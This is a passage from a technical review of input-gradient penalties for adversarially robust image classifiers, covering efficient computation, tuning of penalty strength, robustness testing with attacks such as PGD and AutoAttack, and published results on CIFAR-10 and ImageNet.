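Finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 5.2 hours with the penalty, 2.1 hours without it, and between 10.8 and 12.1 hours with 7-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, the penalty raised training time from 20 hours to about 33 on four consumer GPUs.

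Avoiding the second differentiation can also reduce the quality of the results. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained an image generator against a critic, a network that scores how real an image looks, and penalised the critic's input gradient. An approximation without double backpropagation gave a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better) of 14.49, compared with 12.08 for an exact penalty on the critic's average score. The result may not apply to classifiers, but it is a good reason to compare an approximation with the exact penalty on a few batches before a long run.

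### Random projections for the Frobenius norm

A penalty on the Jacobian J takes more compute, because the exact Frobenius norm needs one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Estimating the norm with random projections needs only one pass.

Write J₁, …, J_K for the rows of J, one per class. Draw a vector v of K random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and combine the scores into the single number v·z, where z is the score vector. One backward pass gives the gradient of this number with respect to the input, which is v₁J₁ + … + v_K J_K. Its squared length is

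Σᵢ vᵢ²‖Jᵢ‖² + Σ_{i≠j} vᵢvⱼ (Jᵢ·Jⱼ)

Every vᵢ² equals 1, so the first sum is exactly ‖J‖_F². Each product vᵢvⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the second sum is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased. Its derivative with respect to the weights is also unbiased, because the expected value is an average over finitely many sign patterns and we can differentiate the estimate for each pattern separately.

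A Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (1, 1) has ‖J‖_F² = 11. Adding the rows with equal random signs gives ±(4, 1), whose squared length is 17. Opposite signs give ±(2, −1), whose squared length is 5. The average is 11, but each draw is off by 6.

Li and colleagues prove that the variance of an average over P draws is (2/P) times the sum of (Jᵢ·Jⱼ)² over all pairs with i ≠ j. The estimate is exact if the rows are orthogonal and noisiest if they are all parallel. With ten classes and one draw, the standard deviation can reach 134% of the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 examples with similar norms and independent draws reduces it to about 13%. Random signs give less noise than normally distributed entries, whose squares vary from draw to draw.

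*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* uses vectors drawn uniformly from the unit sphere instead of random signs. Each squared entry averages 1/K, so the squared length must be multiplied by K. The paper includes this factor in its algorithm but omits it from its printed sampling formula. Networks trained with one projection per example and batches of 100 were nearly identical to those trained with the exact norm. Training took 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

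*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* found in 2017 that using a single projection was no less accurate than using the full norm when training on 2,000 MNIST images. It also found that penalising the Jacobian of the scores worked somewhat better than penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities.

Two programming errors are easy to make here. The first is to average the gradients from P projections before squaring, which gives an expected result of ‖J‖_F²/P. The program must square each gradient first. The second is to differentiate the plain sum of the scores, which fixes v at (1, …, 1) and always gives 17 in the example. In a classifier, this penalises a harmless rise in all scores together and can miss harmful responses. When Li and colleagues replaced the penalty on the critic's average score with one using random signs, the distance improved from 12.08 to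 11.03 with the same amount of computation per penalty.

Random vectors can also act on the input. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes both versions but uses the output version in practice because the input version needs an extra forward pass. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) uses the first-order relation behind Bishop's result to estimate the norm from network outputs alone. It averages the squared change in the outputs under small Gaussian input noise and divides by the noise variance. The weight update then needs only ordinary backpropagation, but curvature biases the estimate if the noise is too large, and rounding error makes it inaccurate if the noise is too small.

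### Estimating other norms without building the Jacobian

The power method, which Roth and colleagues link to iterative attacks, also estimates the spectral norm of J. Automatic differentiation can compute each product with J or its transpose without storing the matrix. The method reappears later for weight matrices, but J differs between examples, so here each example needs its own vector.

Stopping early gives a value that is too low, because multiplying a vector of length 1 by J cannot produce a vector longer than the spectral norm. Suppose J has singular values 3 and 2 and the starting vector has equal components along the two directions. The estimate is 2.55 at the start, 2.86 after one round and 2.97 after two. If the two largest singular values are closer together, the vector takes longer to align with the top direction, but misalignment causes a smaller error in the norm estimate.

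When the norm is the length of the matrix's longest row, the corresponding power method can return the wrong value however many steps it runs. Tsyganov and colleagues apply it to the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). If the random starting vector makes the second output larger than the first, which happens with probability 0.295, every later step stays on the second row and the method returns 1 instead of 2.

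To approximate the largest column length of J, their own method estimates the diagonal of JᵀJ, which holds the squared column lengths. They draw a vector r of random signs with one entry per input coordinate, compute JᵀJr, and multiply it entry by entry by r. Each entry of the product equals the squared length of the corresponding column plus cross terms that average to zero. They average several draws, pick the column with the largest estimate, and compute its length exactly. Noise in the estimates can still make them pick the wrong column.

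The image experiments used one Jacobian product for the Frobenius norm, three in sequence for the spectral norm and five for the largest column length. Four of those five can run in parallel.

### Computing the penalty only at some steps

The program can also skip the penalty in most training steps. Li and colleagues compute it at every 16th update of the critic and multiply it by 16 to keep its average contribution, and so the effective λ, unchanged. Based on the pass counts for double backpropagation, 15 ordinary steps and one penalised step average about 2.2 passes per step, 9% more than ordinary training.

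Tsyganov and colleagues computed their penalty only once every 50 steps and gained up to one point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, with negligible extra time. A gain in clean accuracy doesn't establish that such infrequent updates preserve robustness. Longer intervals also concentrate the penalty into a few large updates, because it is multiplied by a factor to compensate for the skipped steps. Gradient clipping, which shrinks updates above a set size, can cancel part of that factor.

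### Scaling the strength to the attack

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimise

0.8 · ℓ + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225. Here ε is the attack size on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and σ is the standard deviation by which they divide the pixels before the network receives them. A pixel change of ε therefore becomes a change of ε/σ = 0.070 at the network's input, and the first-order rise in the loss is (ε/σ)‖g‖₁. Leaving out σ would make the penalty about 4.4 times too weak.

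Dividing the whole objective by 0.8 gives ℓ + 1.5 · (ε/σ)‖g‖₁. To first order, this matches one-step adversarial training with attacks of size 6/255, which is 1.5 times the 4/255 used in the main test. The extra strength does not automatically compensate for anything, so an engineer should treat the factor of 1.5 as a setting to tune.

Dividing the pixels by 0.225 multiplies the input gradient by 0.225 and its squared norm by 0.051, so with a squared-norm penalty, a λ tuned on raw pixels is about 20 times weaker on normalised ones. Conventions for λ also differ by a factor of two. Finlay and Oberman write λ/2 in their objective but λ in their algorithm.

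### The start of training

A penalty strength that suits a smooth network can be too high for one that is not yet smooth. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average ℓ1 input gradient of 3,892 for an ordinary Swin Transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one. They do not state whether these norms refer to raw or normalised pixels. With their penalty weights, the penalty on the ordinary network would be about 73 if the pixels are raw and 326 if they are normalised.

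A network that gives all 1,000 classes the same score has a cross-entropy loss of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and an input gradient of zero. Its objective is therefore about 5.5, far below that of the accurate but steep network. Gradient descent can lower the objective quickly by destroying what the network has learned.

Raising the penalty's weight gradually gives the network time to become smoother while it still has to classify. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raise it linearly over the first five epochs (passes through the training set). They also halve the adversarial recipe's peak learning rate to 0.000625 and start the learning-rate warm-up at 0.00001.

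They use AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradient size. This keeps the steps moderate when the penalty's gradient is huge, but it doesn't restore the balance between penalty and loss, so the penalty's weight still needs a warm-up. They report that with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate, performance crashed at the penalty strengths needed to rival adversarial training. This happened even in networks with smooth activation functions, which cope much better with the penalty than ReLU networks do.

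### Signs of a wrong strength

The training log should show the unweighted loss, the weighted penalty and the gradient norm separately, because the total can fall while the loss rises. It should also include clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, both measured on held-out images.

These signs point to too much strength:

- The loss settles near log K for K classes, 2.3 for ten or 6.9 for a thousand, while the gradient norm approaches zero. The network is then giving nearly the same scores to every input.
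- The scores shrink as fast as the Jacobian, which leaves the ratio of margin to gradient norm unchanged.
- Clean accuracy falls steeply for little robustness. When Finlay and Oberman raised λ from 0.1 to 1 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 penalty, clean error rose from 8% to 20%, while the average size of the smallest successful attack grew only from 0.63 to 0.81.

These suggest too little:

- The weighted penalty is a tiny fraction of the loss from the beginning, and the gradient norm stays close to that of an unpenalised network.
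- The norm falls on training images but not on held-out ones, although overfitting can cause this at any strength.
- Clean accuracy hardly changes and attacks still succeed. On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman's λ = 0.1 raised clean error, counting a prediction as correct if the true class was among the top five, from 6.9% to only 7.7%. An ℓ∞ attack of size 2/255 still produced an error of 71%.

A collapse in the first few epochs can come from too large a λ, a high learning rate or a missing warm-up. Lengthening the warm-up and lowering the learning rate at the same λ shows whether λ is too large.

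## Testing whether a penalised network is robust

A gradient penalty lowers the slope at the training images, and the training log shows whether it has. But an attacker needs only one point where the network fails within the allowed distance of an image, and neither the penalty nor the log covers every point within that distance. A test has to search around each image, using attacks that don't all rely on the gradient at the image itself.

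### How a network with small gradients can be fragile

Saturated confidence is one cause, because it makes the input gradient nearly vanish however steep the scores are. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this in an ordinary 50-layer residual network for ImageNet, which still classified 0.25% of 10,000 images correctly after a ten-step attack. The average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient was 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the others. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks described below, reduced the accuracy to zero. The ten-step attack had probably failed on the 0.25% because it had almost no gradient to follow.

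Rounding can turn a tiny gradient into an exact zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a class whose score is more than about 104 below the top score gets a probability of exactly 0. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes two-class networks for voting data that often predicted exactly (1, 0) or (0, 1) and gave zero gradients under attack. The paper attributes this to the limits of floating-point numbers.

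Curvature can make a network fragile even without saturation. Finlay and Oberman prove that no perturbation up to size ε can change the prediction if

ε‖g‖ + ω(ε) < ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)

where g is the input gradient, measured in the norm dual to the attack's, ω(ε) is the largest error of the first-order approximation, and ℓ₀ is the smallest loss at which the network misclassifies. A gradient penalty directly lowers only the first term. For a smooth loss, the second-order expansion shows where the error comes from:

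ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its largest eigenvalue ν is the greatest upward curvature in any direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this expansion to bound the ℓ2 distance to misclassification. Let c = ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) be the rise in loss that changes the prediction. A perturbation of length r raises the approximated loss by at most ‖g‖₂r + ½νr², so the distance is at least

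(√(‖g‖₂² + 2νc) − ‖g‖₂) / ν

Within the approximation, the bound is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. With c = 0.5 and ‖g‖₂ = 0.1, the distance is 5 if there is no curvature, 0.905 if ν = 1 and 0.0990 if ν = 100. Halving the gradient doubles the distance if there is no curvature, but only raises it to 0.0995 if ν = 100. When curvature is this high, a heavier gradient penalty does little unless it also lowers the curvature.

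A function of one variable shows the extreme case. Suppose the data point is at t = 0 and the margin is

m(t) = 1 − 2500t²

The margin's slope is zero at the data point, so a penalty on the loss gradient or on the Jacobian is also zero there, and a sign-step attack that starts there doesn't move. But the margin reaches zero at t = 0.02, where its slope is −100. An attack that starts from any other nearby point has a nonzero slope to follow from its first step.

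The drop can be even harder to detect in a ReLU network. The margin 1 − 100·max(0, |t| − 0.01) also reaches zero at |t| = 0.02, but it is flat within 0.01 of the data point, so its second derivative there is zero as well. If the attacker can move by up to 0.03 and starts at a random point in that range, the starting point is on the flat part with probability 1/3. The probability that ten independent starting points are all on the flat part is about 1 in 59,000.

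### Penalties on curvature and local linearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed penalising curvature directly. They had found that fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples sharply lowered the curvature of its loss, and they wanted to know whether low curvature itself caused the robustness. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away:

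ℓ + λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

Here z is the sign of the input gradient, scaled to length 1. For small h the difference is about h·Hz, where H is the Hessian, so the penalty measures curvature along z. Averaging over random directions would cover the whole Hessian, but only a few of its eigenvalues were large, and the gradient pointed roughly along the top eigenvector. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and that eigenvector was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

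They fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with this penalty for 20 epochs. Under a 20-step ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255, the robust accuracy of a wide residual network rose from 0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. The network's clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 83.1%. Anyone reusing their step length, h = 1.5, should check the pixel scale. They state that pixels run from 0 to 255, in which case the step would change each colour value by only 0.027 of a grey level. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would change each value by about 7/255, which is close to the attack size.

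A year later, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the largest departure from linearity anywhere within the attack's range:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·g|

By the triangle inequality, a perturbation δ can change the loss by at most |δ·g| + γ(ε, x). Their objective penalises both parts:

ℓ + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|δ*·g|

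where δ* is the perturbation that attains the maximum. Training looks for δ* with a few gradient steps from a random start. In the ReLU example with ε = 0.03, two starts in three would find the drop. CURE would have no direction to test there, because the gradient at the data point is zero.

On ImageNet, the penalised network trained with two search steps had a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 4/255, against 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps, though these accuracies were measured on only 1,000 test images. Training took 7 hours instead of 36. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalised network had 52.8% accuracy under the strongest attack, against 49.8% for adversarial training with the same architecture. The same attack reduced a published CURE network to 37.6%. This network may not be one of those in the original CURE paper, because its clean accuracy of 80.8% matches neither of the two reported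 there.

Later work built curvature control into the network. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on new ones. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives an upper bound on the curvature of a whole network and uses it as a penalty. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, this bound is a sum with one term per layer.

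A plain gradient penalty can also reduce curvature when the activation functions are smooth. In a Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained this way, the average norm of the Hessian at the test images was 0.79, compared with 0.75 after adversarial training and about a million after ordinary training. The average ℓ2 gradient norm was 0.31 with both defences. But when they moved from the images towards the points found by a five-step attack, the gradient and the curvature both grew faster in the penalised network. Even measuring curvature at the test images would not have revealed this difference.

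### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker. The attack then fails to find perturbations that exist, so measured robust accuracy is too high. Saturated confidence, flat regions around the data and jagged loss surfaces all cause masking. On a jagged surface, the gradient changes so quickly that it does not predict the loss a short distance away.

Training against weak attacks can produce such a surface. Qin and colleagues measured departures from linearity of around 10 in networks adversarially trained with one or two attack steps, compared with around 0.1 for four or more. Under their strongest attack, robust accuracy was 0% for networks trained with one or two steps and about 46% for those trained with four or more. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network with one-step attacks, and its accuracy was 52% against the one-step attack but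 only 9.8% against a 100-step attack. Their gradient-penalised network did not collapse in this way.

Many published defences proved less robust than reported because of masking. Johnson and Rim (2026) report in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that a 2018 survey found that most of the defences at one conference relied on masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a more recent case involving TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed inputs. Researchers found that its robustness had been overestimated because certain hyperparameter settings caused masking. TRADES is not a gradient penalty, and it is unclear whether any re-evaluation in 2025 or 2026 has overturned a gradient-penalty result. Still, the case is a reason to repeat the tests whenever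 λ or the training schedule changes.

The tests below start with the attack that needs the least compute and end with checks on whether the attacks are working. All of them should use the same held-out images.

### A many-step attack with restarts

The basic test is projected gradient ascent (PGD), with about 100 steps and several random starting points per image. An image counts as robust only if every run fails. For an attack size of 4/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used steps of 1/255. Attacking the difference between the scores as well as the cross-entropy loss is worthwhile, because Qin and colleagues found that attacking the score difference lowered accuracy further.

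The tester should then increase the number of attack steps until the accuracy stops falling. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an accuracy of 41.4% for CURE with 20 steps and 41.1% with both 40 and 100, so the attack had converged. If the accuracy is much lower with many steps than with one, the loss surface is probably jagged. If the accuracy rises with more steps, the attack has a fault, such as a badly chosen step size.

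Convergence alone doesn't show that an attack is strong. Johnson and Rim attacked an ordinary network for MNIST digits with 20 runs of 1,000 steps each and fooled it on 9.8% of the images. AutoAttack fooled it on 28.0% at the same attack size.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove the hand-tuning that makes PGD results unreliable. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it withstands all of them:

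- APGD is a version of PGD that reduces its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. It attacks the cross-entropy loss.
- Targeted APGD runs the same search towards several wrong classes in turn, using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
- Targeted FAB looks for the closest point across the decision boundary instead of the highest loss within a fixed distance.
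- Square changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The scale-free loss is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR. In its untargeted form it equals

(highest wrong score − correct score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so inflated scores can't make the gradient vanish as they can with cross-entropy. The formula needs at least three classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* used a modified version for its two-class networks, and this overcame the zero gradients.

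If AutoAttack succeeds much more often than PGD, the PGD test overestimated the network's robustness. The penalty may not be the cause, so the comparison should include an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of their penalised network by 7.1 points, from 46.7% to 39.6%, and that of the adversarially trained network by 6.8 points. These similar drops give no sign that the penalty caused extra gradient masking.

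They also checked that AutoAttack had converged on their ImageNet network. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and an extended version with two more attacks raised it by 0.08.

### Gradient-free and transferred attacks

An attacker who knows the weights can do everything an attacker without them can. Gradient-based attacks should therefore succeed at least as often as attacks that don't use the network's gradients. If they succeed less often, the gradients are probably misleading.

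Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested CURE with SPSA, which estimates slopes from the outputs at randomly perturbed inputs. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA and 41.1% under PGD, so PGD was the stronger attack overall, as expected. An image-by-image comparison showed that SPSA did better on a few images. Average accuracies can hide such cases, so it is best to count the network as fooled on an image if any attack succeeds. Finlay and Oberman did the equivalent for distances by using the closest adversarial image that any of four attacks found. PGD found the closest one for most images, but another attack did for a significant portion, so using PGD alone would have overstated the robustness.

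A transferred attack computes perturbations on another network, the source, and applies them to the network under test. If transferred perturbations do more damage than direct ones, the tested network's own gradients guided the direct attack poorly. An adversarially trained source is the better choice, because *RobustBlack* (2024) found on 1,000 ImageNet images that the input gradients of robust networks align better with those of other robust networks than with those of ordinary ones. But even with robust sources, the best attack succeeded on only 12.5% of attempts against the strongest defence, so a network that withstands transferred attacks may only have faced weak ones.

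Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used PGD to craft adversarial examples on their adversarially trained Swin Transformer, then transferred them to the penalised network. The network's accuracy was 63.6% on these examples, compared with 54% under direct PGD and 51.6% under AutoAttack, so the direct attacks were stronger.

### Raising the attack size until accuracy is zero

Every network must fail if the perturbation is large enough. With pixels between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the classes apart. If accuracy levels off well above zero as the perturbation size grows, this shows that the attack no longer works. Accuracy must also never rise with perturbation size, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller size is still allowed at a larger one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a network whose accuracy under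 APGD did rise.

*Keep It Real* (2025) used a large attack size and 400 PGD steps to test defences that pass each image through a compression model before classifying it. One defence kept its accuracy when the others failed. Replacing that defence's gradients with random noise gave a comparable result, so the real gradients were no more useful to the attack than noise. This control takes no more compute than the attack itself and is worth running after any suspicious plateau in accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested their penalised network at attack sizes up to 32/255, and its accuracy fell smoothly towards zero.

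### The distribution of gradient norms

The last test measures the size of the input gradient on every test image. It reports the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles, the maximum, and the share of images where the gradient is zero or close to it. Many values near zero suggest saturation, which makes apparent robustness to cross-entropy attacks hard to trust. A long upper tail shows that the network is still very sensitive on some images despite the penalty.

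A penalty can lower the mean gradient norm while making the tail worse. Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, penalised the derivatives at every layer of small MNIST networks. In one network, the mean gradient norm fell from 0.135 to 0.092, but the maximum rose from 12.5 to 19.7. A penalty that has no effect leaves both the mean and the tail almost unchanged. In their smallest ReLU network, the mean was 0.170 with an ordinary input-gradient penalty and 0.169 without it, and the 99th percentile was 3.05 with it and 3.01 without it. That comparison can't show how a gradient penalty strong enough to have an effect would change the tail.

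*DRIFT* (2025) adds a check that the gradients are correct. For random unit directions v, it compares v·g with the measured slope

(ℓ(x + ηv) − ℓ(x − ηv)) / 2η

for η between 0.0001 and 0.01. A large mismatch means that the gradient doesn't describe the loss even nearby. But this check would pass the function m(t) = 1 − 2500t², because the changes on the two sides cancel and the measured slope is zero. The one-sided slope (m(0.01) − m(0))/0.01 is −25, so it is worth computing both. Random directions can still miss a steep one, which is why it also helps to record the gradient norm along the path of an attack.

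### A claim from August 2026

Johnson and Rim propose a penalty that needs no derivative with respect to the input. They write a ReLU network as a fixed affine map plus an input-dependent correction of low rank, which acts along only a few directions. The forward pass gives the correction's output directions. Training shifts the scores along these directions, and the penalty discourages the prediction from changing. They argue that the resulting robustness does not appear to come from gradient masking, because transferred attacks did less damage than direct ones.

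They measure attack size as the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by that of the image. At a size of 0.075, their MNIST network had these accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.53% |
| AutoAttack, applied directly | 94.94% |
| Examples from a second network with the same penalty | 97.28% |
| Examples from an ordinary network | 98.47% |

The order is right, but the transfer test was weak. Johnson and Rim say they transferred the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found, which suggests that they left the other images unperturbed. AutoAttack fooled the ordinary network on 11.1% of the images, so even perfect transfer could have lowered the accuracy only to about 88%. If the second penalised network was as robust as the first, it supplied adversarial examples for only about 5% of the images. Perfect transfer would then have given an accuracy of about 95%, the same as the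 direct attack, so this source could hardly have revealed masking. Neither source was adversarially trained.

The other tests give better support. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square attack, and as a whole it succeeded more often than Johnson and Rim's PGD attack with 50 runs of 500 steps. In the ℓ∞ norm, accuracy fell steadily from 99.1% at a perturbation size of 0.01 to 12.6% at 0.15. The ℓ2 sweep stopped while accuracy was still 60.3%, so it does not show that accuracy reaches zero. They do not report the distribution of input-gradient norms.

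Their claim to match 40-step adversarial training holds only for perturbations up to size 0.012, where there is little robustness to gain, since the ordinary network still classified 99.1% of the images correctly. A more demanding masking test would have been easy to run, because they had already trained comparison networks with 3-step and 40-step PGD. They could have computed a full-size perturbation for every test image on one of these networks, whether or not it fooled that network, and applied it to the penalised network.

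## What gradient penalties change in a network and how much robustness they add

On ImageNet, a gradient penalty has raised a network's robust accuracy from zero to about 52%, within five points of adversarial training. Earlier results with similar penalties were weaker. Whether training succeeds can depend on the activation function, but the reason is still uncertain.

### Early results on small images

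In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, notMNIST and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, to compare double backpropagation with defensive distillation and with adversarial training, which used the sign step at ε = 0.3. They generated sign-step examples from each network and tested all the networks on them.

The penalised networks were usually the most accurate on adversarial examples transferred from other networks when perturbations were large, though adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at sizes up to 0.3. But Ross and Doshi-Velez concede that the penalised networks seem vulnerable to attacks computed on the networks themselves. Their choice of λ also favoured resistance to transferred examples, because they took the value with the best validation accuracy on transferred sign-step examples among those that kept at least 97% of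 the clean accuracy.

On SVHN, combining the gradient penalty with adversarial training gave the best accuracy against direct attacks and against adversarial examples computed on ordinary networks. The two defences failed on different images. However, none of the networks stayed accurate on adversarial examples computed on a penalised network.

Two years later, Finlay and Oberman tested penalties against much stronger attacks. They trained 34-layer residual networks with ReLU on CIFAR-10, using the squared ℓ1 penalty and finite differences. They attacked 1,000 test images and kept the best of their four attacks on each. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their ℓ∞ results were:

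| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about five points, which against attacks of size 8/255 holds only for the network they adversarially trained at 2/255. The one trained at 8/255 was 12.7 points ahead of the best penalised network, although its clean accuracy was 7.3 points lower. The penalty was not a better compromise between clean and robust accuracy either, because the network adversarially trained at 2/255 beat the λ = 1 network in every column. The penalty's advantage was that training took about half as long.

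The penalty looked better against ℓ2 attacks. With a squared ℓ2 penalty and λ = 1, the smallest successful perturbation had an average length of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.12 for ordinary training. But the adversarial training had used ℓ∞ perturbations, so that network was tested in a norm it had not been trained for.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman's squared ℓ2 penalty with λ = 1 raised top-five accuracy at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.7%. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 4.1%. They did not train an adversarial network for comparison because it would have taken too long, so the experiment does not show how far the penalty trailed adversarial training on large images.

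Their CIFAR-10 measurements also show how the penalty changed the network. They measured the gradient of the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which does not vanish when the prediction becomes confident:

| Training | Mean ℓ2 gradient norm | Largest ℓ2 gradient norm | First-order error at distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 122 | 1.80 |
| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
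| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.40 | 2.52 | 0.02 |

The mean gradient norm fell by a factor of nine and the largest by a factor of about 90, which is consistent with the squared penalty acting most strongly on large gradients. The last column estimates the largest error of a first-order prediction within that distance. This error also fell, so the penalised network was much closer to linear around the images. Smaller scores could explain part of these reductions, but not the longer distances that the attacks needed.

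Finlay and Oberman also certified the λ = 1 network with randomised smoothing. This method takes a vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image and guarantees that the result stays the same for any change to the image within some ℓ2 radius. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 37% for the penalised network and 8% for an ordinary one. Earlier work had reached 43% by training on noisy images and 57% by adding adversarial training. The guarantee applies to the vote, which takes tens of thousands of network evaluations per image, not to the network's single prediction.

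### A transformer on ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman wrote that gradient penalties that predated their own were not competitive with multi-step adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reviewed the later literature in 2024 and found no competitive result on ImageNet. They suspected that this was partly due to the architecture.

They first measured gradients in published networks. The average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient was about a hundredth as large in an adversarially trained Swin-B, the base size of the Swin Transformer, as in an ordinary one. Within the robust network, the average was 11 on images it still classified correctly under a ten-step attack and 76 on the rest. Small gradients could be either a cause of robustness or a result of it, so they trained a network to have small gradients and then attacked it.

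The training used the ℓ1 input-gradient penalty on a pretrained Swin-B, with the usual image augmentations but no adversarial examples. For comparison, they adversarially trained the same starting network with a three-step attack of size 4/255. AutoAttack gave these results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
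| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At 4/255, the penalised network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network, had slightly higher clean accuracy, and took 63% as long per batch to train. The small gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 are less informative because the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say that adversarial training at a smaller size might widen those gaps. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results support this caution. At 2/255, their network adversarially trained for that size was 6.1 points more accurate than the one trained for 8/255.

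Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used 100-step PGD for larger attacks. The penalised network fell further behind as the attacks grew, but the gap stayed below ten points for attacks up to 32/255.

The adversarial baseline was strong, since a published Swin-B with the same training recipe scored 56.2% in their tests. The larger Swin-L scored 59.6% with adversarial training, a useful reference point for 2024. They did not apply the gradient penalty to a Swin-L, so the two methods can be compared only on the smaller network. They also report a single accuracy for each setting, without a spread over repeated training runs. The 4.5-point gap at 4/255 is large enough to take seriously, but the 0.6-point difference in clean accuracy may be noise.

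A CIFAR-10 experiment with an 18-layer residual network gave a similar result. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the penalised network had 39.6% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 42.1%. Clean accuracy was 77.7% with the penalty and 69.8% with adversarial training.

However, this baseline looks weak. A network that Finlay and Oberman adversarially trained at 8/255 had 83.7% clean accuracy and 54.0% robust accuracy, although the architecture and attacks were different. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also label their CIFAR-10 baseline as trained with attacks of size 4, half the size used in the test. A stronger baseline might have beaten the penalty by more.

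### A stronger penalty

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then tried other penalty strengths on Swin-B. They kept the weights on the penalty and the classification loss at a total of 2, so raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 lowered the loss's weight from 0.8 to 0.6. This increased the ratio of penalty weight to loss weight by 56%, from 1.5 to 2.3.

The highest robust accuracy in the sweep of penalty strengths was 52.5%, a rise of 0.9 points but still 3.6 points below adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. To save time, the original penalised network was fine-tuned for 30 epochs at each new strength, so some of the change may come from the additional training.

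Finlay and Oberman's first increases in penalty strength had sacrificed much less clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy at 8/255 by 11.7 points and reduced clean accuracy by 2.6 points. An engineer tuning λ can expect to lose more clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy as the penalty grows.

### ReLU and smooth activation functions

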